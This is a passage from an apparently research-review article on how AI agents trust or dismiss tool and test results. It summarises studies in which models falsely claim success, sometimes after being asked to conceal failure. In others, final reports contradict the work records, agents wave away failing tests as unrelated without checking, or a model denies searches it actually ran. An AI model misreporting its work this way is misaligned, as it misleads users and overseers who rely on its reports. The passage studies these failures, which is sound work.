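| False success, GPT-5.6 Terra | 25.0 | 5.5 | 2.0 |
| False success, Nemotron Super 3 | 26.5 | 20.5 | 2.0 |
| False success, Llama 3.1 8B | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The 22.8% depends heavily on how the tasks pressured the model. A fifth of them required a choice between fixed answers, and on those the three larger models falsely claimed success 85.0% of the time. Another fifth included a request to conceal the failure. The remaining three-fifths produced almost no false claims. Since these three models averaged 28.5% overall, their rate on the concealment tasks must have been about 57% (5 × 28.5 − 85.0). A user who applies no such pressure should therefore expect a far lower rate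 of false claims than the average.

Every tool in this experiment failed, so the models had no correct result to disbelieve and, unlike the model in the 492-versus-491 case, no usable value to misquote. The required fields clearly reduced false claims, but without any successful tool calls, the experiment can't show whether the same fields would make a model deny a real success. The paper reports no second round of labelling to check the first.

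Agents also make false claims at the end of long projects. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build or improve other agents, then compared their final reports with the records of their work. The records contradicted claims of completion in 6 of 42 reports on newly built agents and 3 of 19 reports on attempts to improve an agent's score. They contradicted none of the reports that admitted partial failure.

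In eight of ten runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Pro added features to an existing agent, the model received feedback during development about a requirement that the finished product still violated. The final product doesn't show whether the model dismissed the feedback, forgot it, or tried and failed to fix the fault.

A post on OpenAI's forum, *Reproducible post-tool confabulation in the 2026 World Cup widget*, describes something closer to disbelief. In the user's account, a model called a sports tool, searched the web and answered from what it found. When the user asked whether this was a simulation, the model concluded that it had made the answer up and denied having run the searches. The post suggests that the trigger was the word "simulation" in the name of an unrelated setting in the tool's documentation. The account is plausible, because Anthropic's audit of Claude Mythos Preview has a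 measure for the same behaviour, "disclaiming tool results". But it is one user's report, and the diagnosis seems to come from a conversation with the model, whose explanations of its own errors are unreliable.

### Failing tests that agents dismiss

For a coding agent, the most important code output is usually a test result. In *FeatureArc*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) had ten agents build 73 software features in successive stages, with 263 stages in all. The agents could write and run their own tests. After each stage, the researchers ran hidden tests of the new behaviour and didn't tell the agent the results.

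In 367 of the 2,630 stages, the last test the agent ran had failed. In 321 of those, the agent stated that the failure was unrelated to its work or had existed beforehand. It could have checked this by running the same test on the code from the start of the stage, but it did so in only 23 cases. This behavior is the closest match to Tool Ignored in the evidence on coding agents, because the agent received a result, gave a reason for disbelieving it, and moved on.

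Some of those dismissals were justified. Stages that ended on a failing test still passed the hidden tests 45.2% of the time, not much less than the 52.7% for stages that ended on a passing test. But the hidden tests covered only new behaviour, so an agent could pass them after dismissing a real fault in older code.

The published percentages also allow a rough estimate of how much damage wrong dismissals could have done:

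| Agent's last test | Stages | Failed the hidden tests | Share of all failed stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | about 1,941 | about 918 | 70% |
| Failed | 367 | about 201 | 15% |
| No test, or no clear result | about 322 | about 185 | 14% |

Only 15% of failed stages ended on a failing test, so the agent wrongly dismissed a final failing result in at most that share. The true share is probably lower, although the table doesn't count cases where the agent dismissed a correct failing result early in a stage and ended on a different, passing test. In 70% of failed stages, the agent accepted a passing test that missed the fault. Failed stages on this benchmark therefore involved trusting a weak test much more often than rejecting a sound one.

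The agent accepted the passing test and so also carried the error into later stages. In 94.9% of stages that followed a failed stage, the agent never noticed the earlier fault. It noticed the fault in 50 stages and made a repair in 34 of those.

Cuadron and Gupta tested the effect of giving agents an outside verdict on their work. After each failed request, they told the agent only that verification had failed and gave it one chance to repair its work. The share of completed chains rose from 51% to 59%. They also randomly rejected correct work by GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The work still passed after about 98% of these needless repair rounds, but the false alarms added up. When Cuadron and Gupta rejected every second correct submission, most of the gain disappeared.

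Agents ignored clear failures in older studies too. *MIRAGE-Bench* (2025) collects cases in which GPT-4o ran a script to check its patch, received output showing errors, and submitted the patch anyway. It includes only such cases, so it can't show how common they were.

A coding agent may also discard correct work when no test result prompts it to. Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026) analysed 16,758 trajectories in *Coherence Collapse* and found that, for two of the agent systems they studied, the agent had edited the right functions but still produced a wrong patch in 60% to 69% of failures. In the largest group of these failures, the agent reached correct code and then overwrote it or kept changing it. The polygon solver that found 8 and answered 12 also abandoned correct work, but these agents had no correct output to reject unless a test had confirmed their code before they overwrote it.

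### Checks that use up the budget

Needless re-checking does more harm on a long task, because every check adds text to a context window of limited size. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek's own report on the model, links the model's frequent "redundant self-verification" to trajectories that often exceeded the limit of 128,000 tokens, especially on tasks that used GitHub and the browser tool Playwright. This lowered the model's final performance, and managing the context better helped.

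This is the most direct statement from a developer that re-checking makes an agent fail. The developer doesn't say how many checks the model made, how many tasks failed because of them, or what the model was checking. A model that reopens a web page to see whether a click worked may be looking for information it never received rather than distrusting a result.

In *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) counted one kind of repeated check, in which agents reran the same tests without having changed the code. Across 1,200 trajectories, this happened in 50% to 83% of tasks, depending on the agent and model, and accounted for up to 5.4% of the cost.

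They give three causes. Sometimes the agent didn't know how to run the project's tests, as when Claude Code ran one test eight times and got the same module error each time. Sometimes the output was cut off or unclear, so the agent reran the test. Sometimes the agent already had a clear result but kept reconsidering the same diagnosis and rerunning the test. Only the third cause resembles distrust of code results, but the 50% to 83% figure covers all three.

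Many of the reruns were probably unnecessary. Hu and colleagues gave the agents general advice, including to rerun tests only when the code or the evidence had changed. With one agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6, reruns fell by 39% and total cost by 42%, while the share of tasks solved stayed at about 73%. The advice also covered repeated reading and script-writing, so fewer reruns explain only part of the saving. With Claude Code, the same advice hardly reduced reruns on one benchmark and increased them on another.

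Something outside the agent can also cause it to repeat a check. *PersonaCodeBench* (2026) describes a GPT-6.1 Sol run in which the agent reran passing tests twice on unchanged code. The paper attributes the loop to a mismatch in what evidence was visible during a session with a simulated user, so the agent may not have doubted the tests.

Double-checking a tool's result is sometimes well worth the effort. A tool may report an error even though the action went through, and an agent that tries again may then activate an account or record an invoice twice. In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026), checking the actual state after an unclear failure raised task success from about 58% to about 80%.

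### What success scores leave out

Most benchmarks for agents report the share of tasks completed, which mixes these behaviours together because an agent can ignore evidence and still succeed. In one of Bronder's experiments, Qwen3-32B gave 21 answers that the available evidence didn't support, and 11 of them happened to be right, so a success score would have credited them. The AgentLens study, cited in *Diffs Are Cheap, Show Me the Trajectory* (2026), found faulty working methods such as blind retries or missing checks in 10.7% of the successful coding runs it examined.

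Agents can also earn similar scores while behaving differently. In *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway*, Qwen3-8B scored 46.4% when the prompt told it how many steps it had, and 47.4% when the software made it stop after five useless results. In the first condition, the model tended to continue until its last permitted step. When the researchers doubled the number of steps, models that were told their step limit made about twice as many calls to the failing tool but got no more answers right.

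Failed tasks are also hard to interpret. An agent that submits a broken patch may have distrusted a correct test, trusted a faulty one, run no tests, or understood the result but been unable to fix the code. Distinguishing these cases requires reading the trajectory.

None of these studies measures how often deployed agents fail because they rejected correct code output. The 15% from *FeatureArc* is a rough upper limit for one kind of rejection on one benchmark, DeepSeek's report gives no rate, and the household and search experiments involve no code interpreter at all. To measure it, researchers would need to know two things: the share of real tasks r in which an agent rejects a correct result, and the amount d by which accepting that result would have raised its chance of success. The share of all tasks lost to rejection would then be

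r × d.

If r = 5% and d = 40 percentage points, rejection would make an agent fail an additional 2% of its tasks. Researchers could estimate r by rerunning the code in a random sample of real trajectories and checking its output independently. To estimate d, they could restore each trajectory to the point of rejection, as Bronder did with the 33 unsupported answers. They could then let the agent continue twice, once as before and once with an instruction to use the result.
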